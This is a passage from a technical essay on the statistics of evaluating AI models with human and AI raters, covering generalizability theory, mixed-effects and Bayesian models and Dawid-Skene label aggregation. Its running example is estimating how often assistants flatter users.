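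### Predicting the reliability of other designs

Let *n*ₛ be the number of scenarios, *n*ᵣ the number of raters and *k* the number of times each rater scores each reply. *Relative error* is the variance that remains in a model's average when the same raters score all the models in the same scenarios:

relative error = *V*(model × scenario) / *n*ₛ + *V*(model × rater) / *n*ᵣ + *V*(model × rater × scenario) / (*n*ᵣ*n*ₛ) + *V*(noise) / (*n*ᵣ*n*ₛ*k*)

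The *generalizability coefficient* is the reliability of those averages for comparing models:

generalizability coefficient = *V*(model) / (*V*(model) + relative error)

The *smallest detectable difference* is the gap between two models' averages that chance alone would exceed only 5% of the time:

smallest detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × relative error)

The 2 accounts for the error in both averages, and the 1.96 comes from the normal distribution. The name is slightly too strong, because if two models truly differ by exactly this amount, the observed gap will be smaller than that about half the time.

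As an example, take variances of 0.20 for models, 0.10 for raters, 0.10 for model-by-rater, 0.30 for model-by-scenario and 0.60 for the residual, with every other term zero. The residual combines the three-way interaction with noise, which a single run can't separate. With 30 scenarios and one rater, relative error is 0.30/30 + 0.10/1 + 0.60/30 = 0.13. The coefficient is then 0.20 / 0.33, or 0.61. The same calculation for other designs gives:

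| Scenarios | Raters | Relative error | Generalizability coefficient | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.130 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.115 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.100 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.083 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 2 | 0.070 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.050 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Doubling the scenarios barely helps, while adding a second rater raises the coefficient to 0.74. With one rater, the coefficient cannot exceed 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.10), or 0.67, because the model-by-rater term doesn't depend on the number of scenarios. If Ruth favors Model A, having her rate more scenarios won't remove that bias. Three raters with 10 scenarios each also give a higher coefficient than one rater with 30, for the same number of ratings.

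In the design with a coefficient of 0.61, the smallest detectable difference between models is a full point. With a model variance of 0.20, only about one pair of models in nine truly differs by that much.

### Comparing models and judging a single model

Those calculations exclude the rater variance of 0.10 because a rater's severity cancels out when the same raters score every model. The effect of a hard scenario that lowers every model's score also cancels out.

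Neither cancels when someone wants to know a single model's level. The relevant quantity is then *absolute error*:

absolute error = relative error + *V*(rater) / *n*ᵣ + *V*(scenario) / *n*ₛ + *V*(rater × scenario) / (*n*ᵣ*n*ₛ)

Replacing relative error with absolute error in the coefficient gives the *dependability coefficient*. With one rater and 30 scenarios, absolute error in the example is 0.13 + 0.10 = 0.23, and dependability is 0.20 / 0.43, or about 0.47. With two raters, dependability rises to 0.63. The same scores are therefore more reliable for choosing between assistants than for certifying one of them.

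### Anand's 350,000 judgments

Anand applied this theory to AI judges. Nine judges scored replies from 42 systems three times each on a scale from 0 to 5, about 350,000 judgments in total. The systems were 14 models, each with three prompt configurations. The scenarios came from three public benchmarks (MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard) and a fourth set that Anand had screened for prompts on which systems' scores differed widely. The judges scored overall quality, so the figures may not carry over to a disposition such as flattery.

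Three of the nine judges were there to test the method. One was deliberately weak, one was an outdated model, and one was a copy of another judge that Anand reached through a different provider. Anand treats the other six, all current models, as the main panel.

| Scenarios from | System's share of variance | One-judge ceiling, nine judges | One-judge ceiling, six judges | Judges needed for 0.8, nine judges | Judges needed for 0.8, six judges |
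|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 4.5% | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 4.1% | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Screened set | 16.6% | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 19.2% | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |

The shares of variance are for the nine-judge panel, and the last two columns assume 30 scenarios. The ceiling is the coefficient that one judge drawn from the panel would approach as the number of scenarios grows without limit. A conventional standard for reliability is 0.8.

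On MT-Bench, the system accounts for less than a twentieth of the variation in single scores. Most of the remaining variation shrinks when scores are averaged over scenarios, but the model-by-judge part does not, so it sets the ceiling on what averaging can achieve. With the six current judges, three of the four ceilings are above 0.8. These ceilings are uncertain because only 42 systems were available to estimate how much systems vary. For MT-Bench, the 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87.

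Anand concludes that evaluators should add judges before adding scenarios. The advice holds for anyone with a single judge, but the figure of 25 judges for MT-Bench also reflects a shortage of scenarios. Anand estimates that benchmark's system variance at 0.044 and its system-by-scenario variance at 0.286. With 30 scenarios, even an unlimited number of judges would only bring the coefficient to 0.044 / (0.044 + 0.286/30), or 0.82, so the last gains needed to reach 0.8 take many more judges. With all 80 MT-Bench prompts, about five judges from the same panel would be enough. When Anand calculates the best way to spend a rating budget, both numbers grow with the budget: 30 scenarios and 4 judges for 120 ratings per system, 60 and 6 for 360, and 108 and 10 for 1,080, with no repeated ratings in any of them.

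Two checks support the method. Anand averaged judges in groups of two or three and compared the remaining model-by-judge variance with the formula's prediction. The ratio of observed to predicted variance was between 0.93 and 1.11. Anand also collected extra sets of replies from twelve of the systems, which created pairs with no true difference. The usual procedure found a difference in 2.5% of these pairs, below the 5% it allows.

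The ceiling applies to human raters too. Anand measured the ratio of rater-by-system variance to system variance in an older set of summaries that both experts and crowd workers had scored. The ratio was 0.07 to 0.13 for AI judges, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers, which implies one-rater ceilings of about 0.88 to 0.93, 0.75 and 0.60 respectively. These figures measure only consistency, not correctness, and they come from one criterion on one dated task, which Anand says probably favors the AI judges.

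### What the figures mean for published comparisons

With one judge and 30 scenarios, the smallest detectable difference ranged from 0.58 to 1.24 points across the four sets. Anand then collected 60 improvements reported in published papers, all on scales that could be converted to 0–5. The median improvement was 0.28 points. Seventeen of the 60 were on MT-Bench, and all 17 were smaller than 0.54 points, the smallest difference one judge could detect with that benchmark's full 80 prompts.

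Some of those improvements are probably real but too small to detect. The calculation also treats the judge as a random draw from the nine-judge panel. If a paper claims only that one named judge prefers its model, that judge's preferences are part of the claim rather than a source of error, and smaller differences are enough to support it. But few readers care what one judge prefers, and most would take a higher score to mean a better model.

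Whether a study measures models or systems matters as much as the panel of judges. On MT-Bench, prompt configurations accounted for 55.7% of the variance between systems. When Anand treated the 14 models, rather than the 42 systems, as the objects of measurement, the ceiling for the nine-judge panel fell from 0.600 to 0.404. The lower figure is usually the relevant one, because a claim about a model's disposition has to hold across the prompts that deployers give the model.

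Reliability also falls when the models are similar. Among ten current frontier models, each with three configurations, differences between systems accounted for 2.8% of the variance on MT-Bench, 1.9% on the screened set and 15.7% on Arena-Hard. One judge would get the order of neighbouring systems in the top ten wrong 45% to 49% of the time, which is close to chance. The true averages of these neighbours were about 0.01 points apart, so confusing them does little harm.

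Screening scenarios can raise the system's share, as it did in Anand's fourth set, but it has a drawback when the evaluator is measuring a disposition. If the evaluator keeps only the scenarios in which some models flatter and others don't, the scores will separate models well but will no longer measure how often models flatter in ordinary use.

### The scoring protocol and pairwise judging

Anand's judges used a general scoring guide. Eight of them also scored MT-Bench replies using the benchmark's own instructions, its 1–10 scale, and its reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. With these, the system's share of variance rose from 4.8% to 8.4%, the one-judge ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. Both sets of figures cover the same 38 systems and 33 prompts. The instructions, scale and reference answers all changed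 together, so the comparison can't show which of them helped.

The number of scenarios needed rises steeply as the coefficient approaches its ceiling. Under MT-Bench's protocol, one judge needs 77 scenarios to reach a coefficient of 0.75 and 209 to reach 0.78, and cannot reach 0.80 with any number of scenarios.

Asking judges which of two replies is better changed the result even more. Four judges compared replies from 12 systems with those of a fixed opponent, GPT-4o mini, on 24 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. The one-judge ceiling was 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1.000, and a single judge reached 0.93 with the 24 prompts. Leaving out the oldest models, which were easy to tell apart, lowered the ceiling only to between 0.954 and 0.974. Part of the model-by-judge interaction in ordinary scores presumably comes from judges who use more of the scale, which widens the gaps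 between models and can't happen when judges only choose between two replies.

Pairwise judging also favors the reply shown first. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply appeared first than when it appeared second, which is more than the median improvement of 7.0 points in 53 published win-rate comparisons. The advantage differed between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25, so it doesn't cancel when every system's reply is shown first. Showing each pair in both orders balances it.

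Even with balanced orders, a design with one judge and 500 prompts could detect only differences of 10.1 points or more, and 37 of the 53 published improvements were smaller than the detection limit for their benchmark. A high coefficient shows that a design can separate the systems in the study, which had win rates from 10% to 87%, but the design may still fail to separate two similar systems. A regulator also can't tell from a win rate against a fixed opponent whether both models flatter too much.

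### When raters also rate each other

Psychologists use a closely related method for groups in which everyone rates everyone else. In *Maximum likelihood estimation of a social relations structural equation model*, Nestler, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2020) explain the *social relations model* with ratings of liking. If person *i* rates person *j*, the rating is:

rating = overall mean + perceiver effect of *i* + target effect of *j* + relationship effect of *i* and *j*

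The perceiver effect is how much person *i* likes people in general, the target effect is how much people in general like person *j*, and the relationship effect is how much *i* likes *j* in particular. For ratings of AI models, these correspond to the rater effect, the model effect and the model-by-rater interaction.

Nestler, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026) point out in *Estimating the reliability of round‐robin judgments with social relations confirmatory factor analyses* that with only one measure of liking, the relationship effect can't be distinguished from measurement error. Asking several questions about the same thing helps separate the two. If *i* reports liking *j* unusually well, and also wants to know *j* better and to become friends, the effect is probably real. Someone collecting ratings of models could likewise ask raters whether a reply flatters, fawns or overpraises. A rater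 who scores one model unusually high on all three questions has a consistent view of that model.

This statistical model suits panels in which AI models judge one another. It has two terms that ordinary generalizability theory lacks. One measures whether AI models that rate others highly also receive high ratings, and the other measures whether an AI model that rates another unusually highly gets an unusually high rating in return. Two AI models from the same company might rate each other unusually highly because each prefers the style they share.

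It also corrects a distortion that simple averages introduce. Suppose four equally good models judge one another but not themselves, and one is 3 points more lenient than the rest. Each of the other three models gets one lenient score among its three, so its average is 1 point higher. The lenient model gets none, so it appears to be the worst of the four. Leaving out judges' scores for their own replies prevents self-preference, but it makes the design incomplete, so the analysis has to correct for differences in severity.

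### Workplace ratings

Researchers on job performance have split scores in this way for decades, and most find that a large part of the variance comes from the rater. Ellington and Wilson (2017), in *The Performance Appraisal Milieu*, cite estimates between 43% and 58% for supervisors' ratings. Jackson and colleagues analysed ratings of 392 managers in a manufacturing company by 244 supervisors. When one supervisor scored one quality, such as teamwork, differences between the managers accounted for 29% of the variance and effects involving the rater for 70%. Averaging the scores over qualities and over about two supervisors per manager brought both shares to around 50%. The specific qualities accounted for only about 1%, so a manager's scores for different qualities mostly reflected one general impression.

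Differences in supervisors' severity count as error here even when the company only wants to rank its managers, because different supervisors rated different people. The same applies to public ratings of AI assistants, so a reliability coefficient from a crossed experiment, where every rater scores every assistant, overstates their reliability.

The rater's share also depends on what else the analyst separates out. In *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues report that earlier studies attributed 25% to 62% of the variance to interactions between the rater and the person rated. Their own analysis of the manufacturing company treated the rater's role (boss, colleague, subordinate or other) as a separate source of variance. For scores on a single quality, interactions with individual raters then accounted for only 8% of the variance,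 and interactions with roles accounted for 26%. Much of what looks like one rater's quirk may be a view that others in the same role share. Ellington and Wilson reach a similar conclusion about work units in a state police organisation. To investigate whether such differences are error at all, an analyst needs a record of the rater's role or situation.

### Depression ratings by language models

*Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026) applied the method to AI models that rate people. Lin combined 11 language models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 judges, which all rated the same 189 interviews. The people interviewed had filled in a standard depression questionnaire, with scores from 0 to 24 and a screening threshold of 10.

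In an analysis of 330 of these judges, the choice of language model accounted for 30.0% of the variance in scores. Stable differences between participants accounted for 10.5%, and the interaction between participants and language models for 8.1%. When Lin repeated the analysis on 86 new interviews, the choice of language model accounted for 26.2% and stable differences between participants for 13.0%. Dependability was 0.11 for a single model with one wording and format. Averaging over all 11 models, five wordings and three formats raised it only to 0.53.

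Most of this damage comes from severity, which matters because screening uses a fixed threshold. Two of the language models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, ranked participants with depression above those without about equally well. In typical configurations, though, Qwen would flag 24 people in 100 and Mistral would flag 80. Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share flagged by a median of 21 percentage points.

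The judges still disagreed after Lin removed differences in severity by having each one flag the same number of people, its highest scorers. Among judges that met a common standard of accuracy, pairs disagreed about 18% of participants on average. This remaining disagreement reflects interactions and noise, which changing the threshold cannot remove.

These numbers are probably worse than a careful clinic would get today. The language models had at most 21 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, and Lin deliberately included a wide range of configurations. A poor configuration increases the variance between judges, as the weak judge did in Anand's panel. Lin's result is still a reason not to report one judge's score as a fact about the person or model rated.

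### Mixed-effects and hierarchical models

The subtraction method works best with complete, balanced data. *Mixed-effects models* handle gaps and yes-or-no answers more easily. They treat some effects as fixed and others as random draws from a population, and they estimate the variance of that population. For reports of flattery, one could write:

logit(probability of "yes") = average + model + rater + scenario + interactions

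Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* derives the variances of generalizability theory from an equation of this kind. It also warns that a test can be much more precise for some models than for others, which a single coefficient doesn't show. If some models almost never flatter in any scenario, nearly all their answers will be the same, and the test will hardly distinguish between them even if its overall reliability is high.

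What a score measures depends on whether the scenarios are treated as fixed or random. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST as AI 800-3, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, its expected performance on all similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test contains only a sample of those questions. In an evaluation of 22 language models on three benchmarks, some pairs of models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A disposition is a tendency across a range of situations, so it is the same kind of quantity as generalized accuracy.

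Keller and colleagues found that mixed-effects models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, but with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of question difficulty, and the analyst can partly check these assumptions.

The statistical models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes two tasks on which a group of AI models averaged about 83%. The AI models were more consistent on each question in the task involving tables of data than in the one involving logical fallacies, but their performance varied more from question to question. Two assistants that each flatter in 20% of replies could differ in the same way. One might always flatter in the same fifth of situations, which a deployer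 could avoid, while the other might flatter unpredictably in any situation.

*Hierarchical Bayesian models* add a prior, which states which values are plausible before seeing the data, and report a range of plausible values for every effect. They also pull each estimate towards the group average, more strongly when the data are weak. In the worked example, if one rater scored an AI model 1 point above average in 30 scenarios, its estimate would be only 0.61 points above average, because the reliability of that score is 0.61. This *partial pooling* makes it less likely that an AI model with few ratings will top a ranking by luck.

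*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting hierarchical models to evaluations that may have fewer than 20 data points each. In one larger example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average over all the questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model put overall performance about midway between the two domains. That is sensible if both domains matter equally, but weighting them equally is a choice about the mix of scenarios rather than a finding about Claude.

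Two of Luettgau and colleagues' defaults need care when data are scarce. Under the prior in this example, the spread between domains is almost certainly below 0.3 logits, yet coding and reasoning turned out to be about 1.8 logits apart. Thousands of answers overrode the prior, but a dozen might not have. They also treat two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. A model with very few ratings has such a wide interval that it could count as equivalent to almost any other model. It is safer to calculate the interval for the difference between the models and check whether every value in it is too small to matter.

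Their example contains no raters, but *Skewed Score* (2025) uses similar Bayesian models to estimate jointly how well the AI models perform and how the graders behave, including any preference graders have for long replies or for their own replies. Its demonstrations use simulated data, so they show that the method can recover such biases when its assumptions hold.

### Many scenarios or many raters

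Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, describe a Google Research simulation of the same trade-off, based on real ratings of toxicity, safety and offensiveness. The researchers varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, and checked how reliably each design detected a difference between two models.

The usual one to five raters per item was often too few, and reliable results often required more than ten. The best split between items and raters per item depended on the measure. More items helped more than additional raters when the aim was to match the majority's answer, but capturing the range of opinion on each item required more raters. With the right split, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough.

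*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that tracking each rater's behavior across items in a simulation raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 for one measure on a set of chatbot conversations. Generalizability theory gives a reason for the increase. A simulation that draws fresh ratings for every item treats a severe rater's habits as noise that averages out over items, but those habits recur each time that person rates.

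The one-rater ceiling concerns the total number of raters, not the number per item. In the worked example with 30 scenarios and one rater, the coefficient was 0.61. If each scenario instead has a different rater, who scores every model's reply in it, the number of ratings is unchanged, but the model-by-rater variance is divided by 30 instead of by 1. Relative error falls from 0.13 to 0.033, and the coefficient rises to 0.86. Anyone collecting ratings with access to many raters should therefore spread the work among them, but have several raters score some of the same scenarios so that the variances can still be estimated.

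## Yes-or-no reports and the Dawid-Skene model

A mixed-effects model can estimate how readily each rater says yes, but not how often that rater is right. A rater who reports flattery in 40% of transcripts may be identifying every case correctly or guessing at random. Dawid and Skene's method estimates each rater's accuracy without an answer key by treating the true answer for each transcript as a latent variable.

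### The hidden answer and the confusion matrix

Each transcript has a true answer that nobody observes, such as whether the assistant flattered the user. The share of transcripts whose true answer is yes is the *prior*, written π. Each rater has a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the rater gives each answer for each true answer. For yes-or-no reports, two numbers determine the whole table. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the rater flags, and *specificity* is the share of the other transcripts that the rater passes. Suppose three raters have these values:

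| Rater | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Paul | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Quentin | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The method also assumes *conditional independence*: once the true answer is fixed, one rater's error gives no information about another's. Ruth misses 10% of flattering transcripts, and she is no likelier to miss the ones that Paul misses. This allows the analyst to multiply the raters' probabilities. The likelihood, which is the probability of all the reports given the prior and the confusion matrices, is then

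*L* = ∏ᵢ [ π ∏ⱼ P(*r*ᵢⱼ | yes) + (1 − π) ∏ⱼ P(*r*ᵢⱼ | no) ]

where *r*ᵢⱼ is rater *j*'s report on transcript *i*. The two terms in the bracket cover the two possible true answers.

Take a prior of 0.3 and a transcript on which Ruth says yes while Paul and Quentin say no:

- Flattery: 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.0324
- No flattery: 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.0168

The probability of flattery given these reports, called the *posterior*, is 0.0324 / (0.0324 + 0.0168), or about 0.66. A majority vote would have been no. Ruth outweighs the other two because her yes is 18 times as likely when there is flattery as when there isn't (0.9 / 0.05). Paul's no is only 2.7 times as likely without flattery as with it, and Quentin's is 1.5 times as likely.

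The posterior also depends on the prior. If only 10% of transcripts contained flattery, the same reports would give a posterior of 0.33. A transcript with a posterior near 0.5 deserves another look. Similarly, *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses the posterior's uncertainty to rank AI judges' verdicts by their risk of error.

### Expectation-maximization

In practice nobody knows the prior or the confusion matrices. If the analyst knew the true answers, counting each rater's errors would be easy. If the analyst knew the error rates, the calculation above would give the probable answers. The *expectation-maximization* algorithm, or EM, alternates between the two:

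1. Set *q*ᵢ, the probability that transcript *i* is a yes, to the share of its raters who said yes.
2. Treat each transcript as a fraction *q*ᵢ of a yes and 1 − *q*ᵢ of a no, and recount. The new prior is the average of *q*ᵢ. A rater's sensitivity is the total *q*ᵢ of the transcripts that the rater flagged, divided by the total *q*ᵢ of all the transcripts that the rater read. Specificity is the same calculation with 1 − *q*ᵢ and the transcripts that the rater passed.
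3. Use these values to recalculate every *q*ᵢ, as in the worked example.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood hardly changes.

Suppose four transcripts have *q* values of 0.9, 0.66, 0.2 and 0.1, and Paul flagged only the first. His new sensitivity is 0.9 / 1.86, or 0.48, and his new specificity is 2.04 / 2.14, or 0.95. If a rater skipped a transcript, the product for that transcript omits that rater's factor.

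EM never lowers the likelihood from one round to the next, but it can stop at a local maximum below the global one, depending on its starting values.

### How agreement reveals accuracy

The method can work without an answer key because good raters agree with one another more than bad ones do. Let *J* be a rater's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This is Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one who guesses. If errors are conditionally independent, the covariance between two raters' reports, a measure of how much they rise and fall together, is

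covariance of *j* and *k* = π(1 − π) *J*ⱼ*J*ₖ

Ruth's *J* is 0.85, Paul's is 0.5 and Quentin's is 0.2. With a prior of 0.3, the covariance is 0.08925 between Ruth and Paul and 0.021 between Quentin and Paul. The first covariance divided by the second is 4.25, which equals Ruth's *J* divided by Quentin's. An analyst who has only the reports can therefore tell that Ruth follows the truth much more closely than Quentin.

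With only two raters, there is a single covariance and no other to compare it with. Their reports form four patterns, whose frequencies provide three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns: the prior, two sensitivities and two specificities. Three raters produce eight patterns and therefore seven independent numbers, just enough for the seven unknowns. This works only if none of the three is guessing, because a rater with a *J* of 0 makes two of the three covariances zero.

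The method overestimates the accuracy of two raters who make the same mistakes, because the shared mistakes raise the covariance between them.

Raters don't have to read every transcript, but the sets they read must overlap. Ibrahim and colleagues proved that the confusion matrices are identifiable when each rater shares transcripts with several others and, for each answer, at least one of those others rarely gives it when it is wrong. One well-trained rater who shares transcripts with everyone can meet the second condition. The organizer doesn't need to know who that rater is, provided every pair of raters shares some transcripts.

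Ibrahim and Fu (2021), in *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, showed how to fill gaps by assigning two raters to overlap with the rest. For yes-or-no reports the idea is simple. If Ruth and Paul share no transcripts, but Ruth shares some with Sofia, Paul shares some with Quentin, and Sofia and Quentin share some with each other, then

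covariance(Ruth, Paul) = covariance(Ruth, Sofia) × covariance(Paul, Quentin) / covariance(Sofia, Quentin)

The division makes the result unreliable if Sofia and Quentin are poor raters, so these jobs should go to the best people available.

### Reversed answers

The covariances stay the same if every *J* changes sign. A second solution, with a prior of 0.7 instead of 0.3, therefore fits the reports above equally well. In it, Ruth has a sensitivity of 0.05 and a specificity of 0.10, and the other two raters are also worse than chance. The transcript that only Ruth flagged has a 34% probability of flattery instead of 66%. This reversal is called *label switching*, and more data cannot prevent it, because both solutions have the same likelihood.

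Switched labels are usually easy to spot. The labels have probably switched if most raters' sensitivity and specificity add up to less than 1, or if the estimated answers contradict most majority votes. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* picks the labeling that agrees better with the majority.

A good starting point for EM also helps. Camilleri and Williams (2020), in *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model*, combined several people's labels for the behaviour of caged mice. They started EM from confusion matrices in which every rater was almost always right. This kept the model's classes matched to the right labels and fitted unseen data better than the best of 30 random starts.

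All these remedies assume that most raters are better than chance. If most of them mistake flattery for honest warmth, the chosen orientation will be wrong. *Anchors*, which are rated transcripts whose true answer is known from outside the ratings, can identify the correct orientation. The analyst fixes *q* at 1 or 0 for these transcripts and estimates the rest with EM.

### Rare behaviours and other failures

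Renjie He (2026), in *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?*, tested the yes-or-no version of the method on medical images, where it goes by the name STAPLE. Doctors use it to combine several people's outlines of, say, a tumour, with each pixel counting as one item. The tests used simulated images with a known truth. They scored each result by its overlap with the true shape, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. With five raters, the results depended heavily on how rare the yes pixels were:

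| Pixels whose true answer is yes | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 20% | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 9% | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| 5% | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| 0.5% | 0.56 | 0.05 |

When real cases are scarce, the estimate of each rater's sensitivity is based on very few of them. The paper describes a feedback loop in which a low sensitivity estimate makes every yes less probable, which lowers the estimate again, until every answer is no. The overlap scores don't establish that this happened, because flagging far too many pixels would also lower them. In another of the experiments, the algorithm did flag more than a majority vote would.

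The simulation was also a difficult test for the method. It shifted each rater's outline in or out at random, which made all the raters more likely to err near the edge of the shape and so violated conditional independence. But transcripts have hard cases too, and the problem of small numbers remains. If 3% of 200 transcripts contain deception, every rater's sensitivity must be estimated from six real cases. He advises against using the method when fewer than 10% of items are positive. One workaround is to add transcripts that probably contain the behaviour and give them a separate prior, so that they improve the sensitivity estimates without inflating the estimated rate for ordinary use.

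The same paper reports that 95% of starting points led to an inferior solution. This figure is probably too high, because it was exactly 95% for three, five, seven and ten raters, which means only the best of 20 runs avoided being counted as inferior each time. That would happen if each run kept its own starting value for the prior instead of re-estimating it. Still, an earlier study of brain scans by Van Leemput and Sabuncu found that EM missed the best solution in 55% of cases with five raters. It takes little computation to run the algorithm from ten or more starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood.

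Dawid-Skene also fails when a rater's skill depends on the subject. In one simulation, three of six raters were accurate on the left half of the image and poor on the right, and the other three were the reverse. Majority vote had an overlap of 0.79 and Dawid-Skene only 0.50, because it averaged each rater's good and bad halves into a single confusion matrix. A version of the model that let accuracy vary across the image did even worse, at 0.44, apparently because it pulled each local estimate towards the misleading average. Raters of AI models could also differ by subject, with one recognizing flattery in poetry and another in chemistry. Separate matrices for each subject would help if there were enough transcripts.

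### Simpler and regularized versions

Several variants reduce the number of error rates to estimate, or keep scarce data from producing extreme ones:

| Version | Assumption about errors | Error rates, yes or no | Error rates, five categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid-Skene | Each rater has a full confusion matrix | 2 per rater | 20 per rater |
| One accuracy per rater ("one coin") | A rater is equally accurate on every true answer | 1 per rater | 1 per rater |
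| MACE | A rater either knows the answer or guesses by habit | 2 per rater | 5 per rater |
| Shared matrix | All raters make the same errors | 2 in total | 20 in total |
| Bayesian shrinkage | Each rater has a matrix, pulled towards a typical one | 2 per rater | 20 per rater |

The one-coin version suits behaviours that are neither rare nor universal. If 3% of transcripts contain deception, it would treat a rater who never reports deception as 97% accurate.

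For yes-or-no reports, MACE has as many parameters per rater as the Dawid-Skene model, but it rules out the reversed solution. The probability that a rater knows the answer equals *J* in MACE, so *J* can't be negative. MACE therefore also can't represent a rater who really is worse than chance.

Liu and Wang (2012), in *TrueLabel + Confusions*, compared Dawid-Skene with a shared matrix and with Bayesian shrinkage. Their shrinkage works like adding imaginary cases to each rater's record. For yes-or-no reports, the default setting adds five positive cases, of which the rater caught four. If Paul caught three of six positive cases, the plain estimate of his sensitivity is 0.50 and the shrunken one is (3 + 4) / (6 + 5), or 0.64. After 600 cases, the addition would hardly change the estimate.

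In simulations with three raters and three categories, plain Dawid-Skene was the most accurate with 2,000 or more items, but its accuracy fell quickly as the number of items decreased. Shrinkage stayed above 90% accuracy throughout. Using a single matrix for all raters was too rigid because the simulated raters differed.

Liu and Wang then analyzed relevance ratings of 48 search results by 148 trained raters. Dawid-Skene again did worst when there were few ratings. Shrinkage beat majority vote only slightly, and only with 30 or more ratings per item. These raters knew that the company monitored their work, so most were probably good. A weighted vote differs little from a plain one when the raters are equally good. The company wanted the confusion matrices mainly to decide which raters needed more training and on what, information that a majority vote can't provide.

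### Comparisons with majority vote

With AI judges, too, the gains in accuracy have been small. Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues (2025), in *SkillAggregation*, applied both methods to small judges, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and to five larger ones. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Task | Judges | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting invented facts in dialogue | 10 small | 76.2 | 76.8 |
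| | 5 large | 80.8 | 80.9 |
| Recognizing truthful answers | 8 small | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| | 5 large | 83.6 | 84.1 |
| Predicting which reply people prefer | 9 small | 63.9 | 64.7 |
| | 5 large | 70.6 | 70.6 |

Sun and colleagues had already removed judges that performed close to chance from two of the tasks, which left less for weighting to correct. The largest gain, 0.8 points on predicting preferences, came partly from giving less weight to judges that favoured whichever reply they saw first. When the researchers showed each pair in both orders, the gain fell to 0.1 points.

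Weighting judges' votes also recovers little accuracy when the judges make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven model families classify the logical relation between two sentences. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation where the same judges erred independently. Across four data sets, Dawid-Skene and votes weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and simulated accuracy.

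The number of items also affects whether Dawid-Skene beats a plain average. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) combined five judges' scores for summaries, dialogue replies and translations, then compared the resulting rankings with people's rankings. On the full sets of 360 to 19,725 items, Dawid-Skene beat the plain average on every task, with a rank correlation of 0.555 against 0.521 for summaries. With 50 items, it was barely ahead on summaries, at 0.529 against 0.526, and slightly behind on translations. Across 30 random panels of five judges, its mean correlation with 50 items was lower than the plain average's on all three tasks.

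MACE did worse than Dawid-Skene on each full set and better on each set of 50, as expected of a version with fewer numbers to estimate. Most of these scores had three or more levels, which gave each judge a large confusion matrix, so yes-or-no reports should need fewer items.

An analyst can check beforehand, without human labels, whether weighting is likely to help. Ahn calculates each judge's average agreement with the others and how much this varies between judges. The more it varied, the more Ahn's own weighted method improved on the plain average.

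*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that using a limited number of human labels to correct the whole panel of judges usually worked better than using them to keep only the most accurate judges.

### From labels to a rate

A disposition is a rate over many situations, so the share of transcripts that contain the behaviour matters more than the verdict on any one transcript. Each AI model should have its own prior in the likelihood, but the models can share the raters' confusion matrices if the raters are equally accurate on each model. EM then estimates a model's rate as the average posterior probability of the behaviour over that model's transcripts.

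Using the same prior for every model would overestimate the flattery rate of models that seldom flatter and underestimate it for models that often do. Given the three reports in the worked example, the probability of flattery is 33% for a model that flatters 10% of the time and 82% for one that flatters half the time.

Counting the transcripts with a posterior above 0.5 would also distort the rate. If 100 transcripts each have a posterior of 0.33, none would count as flattery, although about 33 of them contain it.

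When the error rates are already known, a simpler calculation is enough. Suppose a judge with sensitivity *s* and specificity *c* reads one model's replies, of which a share θ are flattering. The judge correctly flags a share *s* of these and wrongly flags a share 1 − *c* of the rest, so the total share flagged is

*p* = *s*θ + (1 − *c*)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

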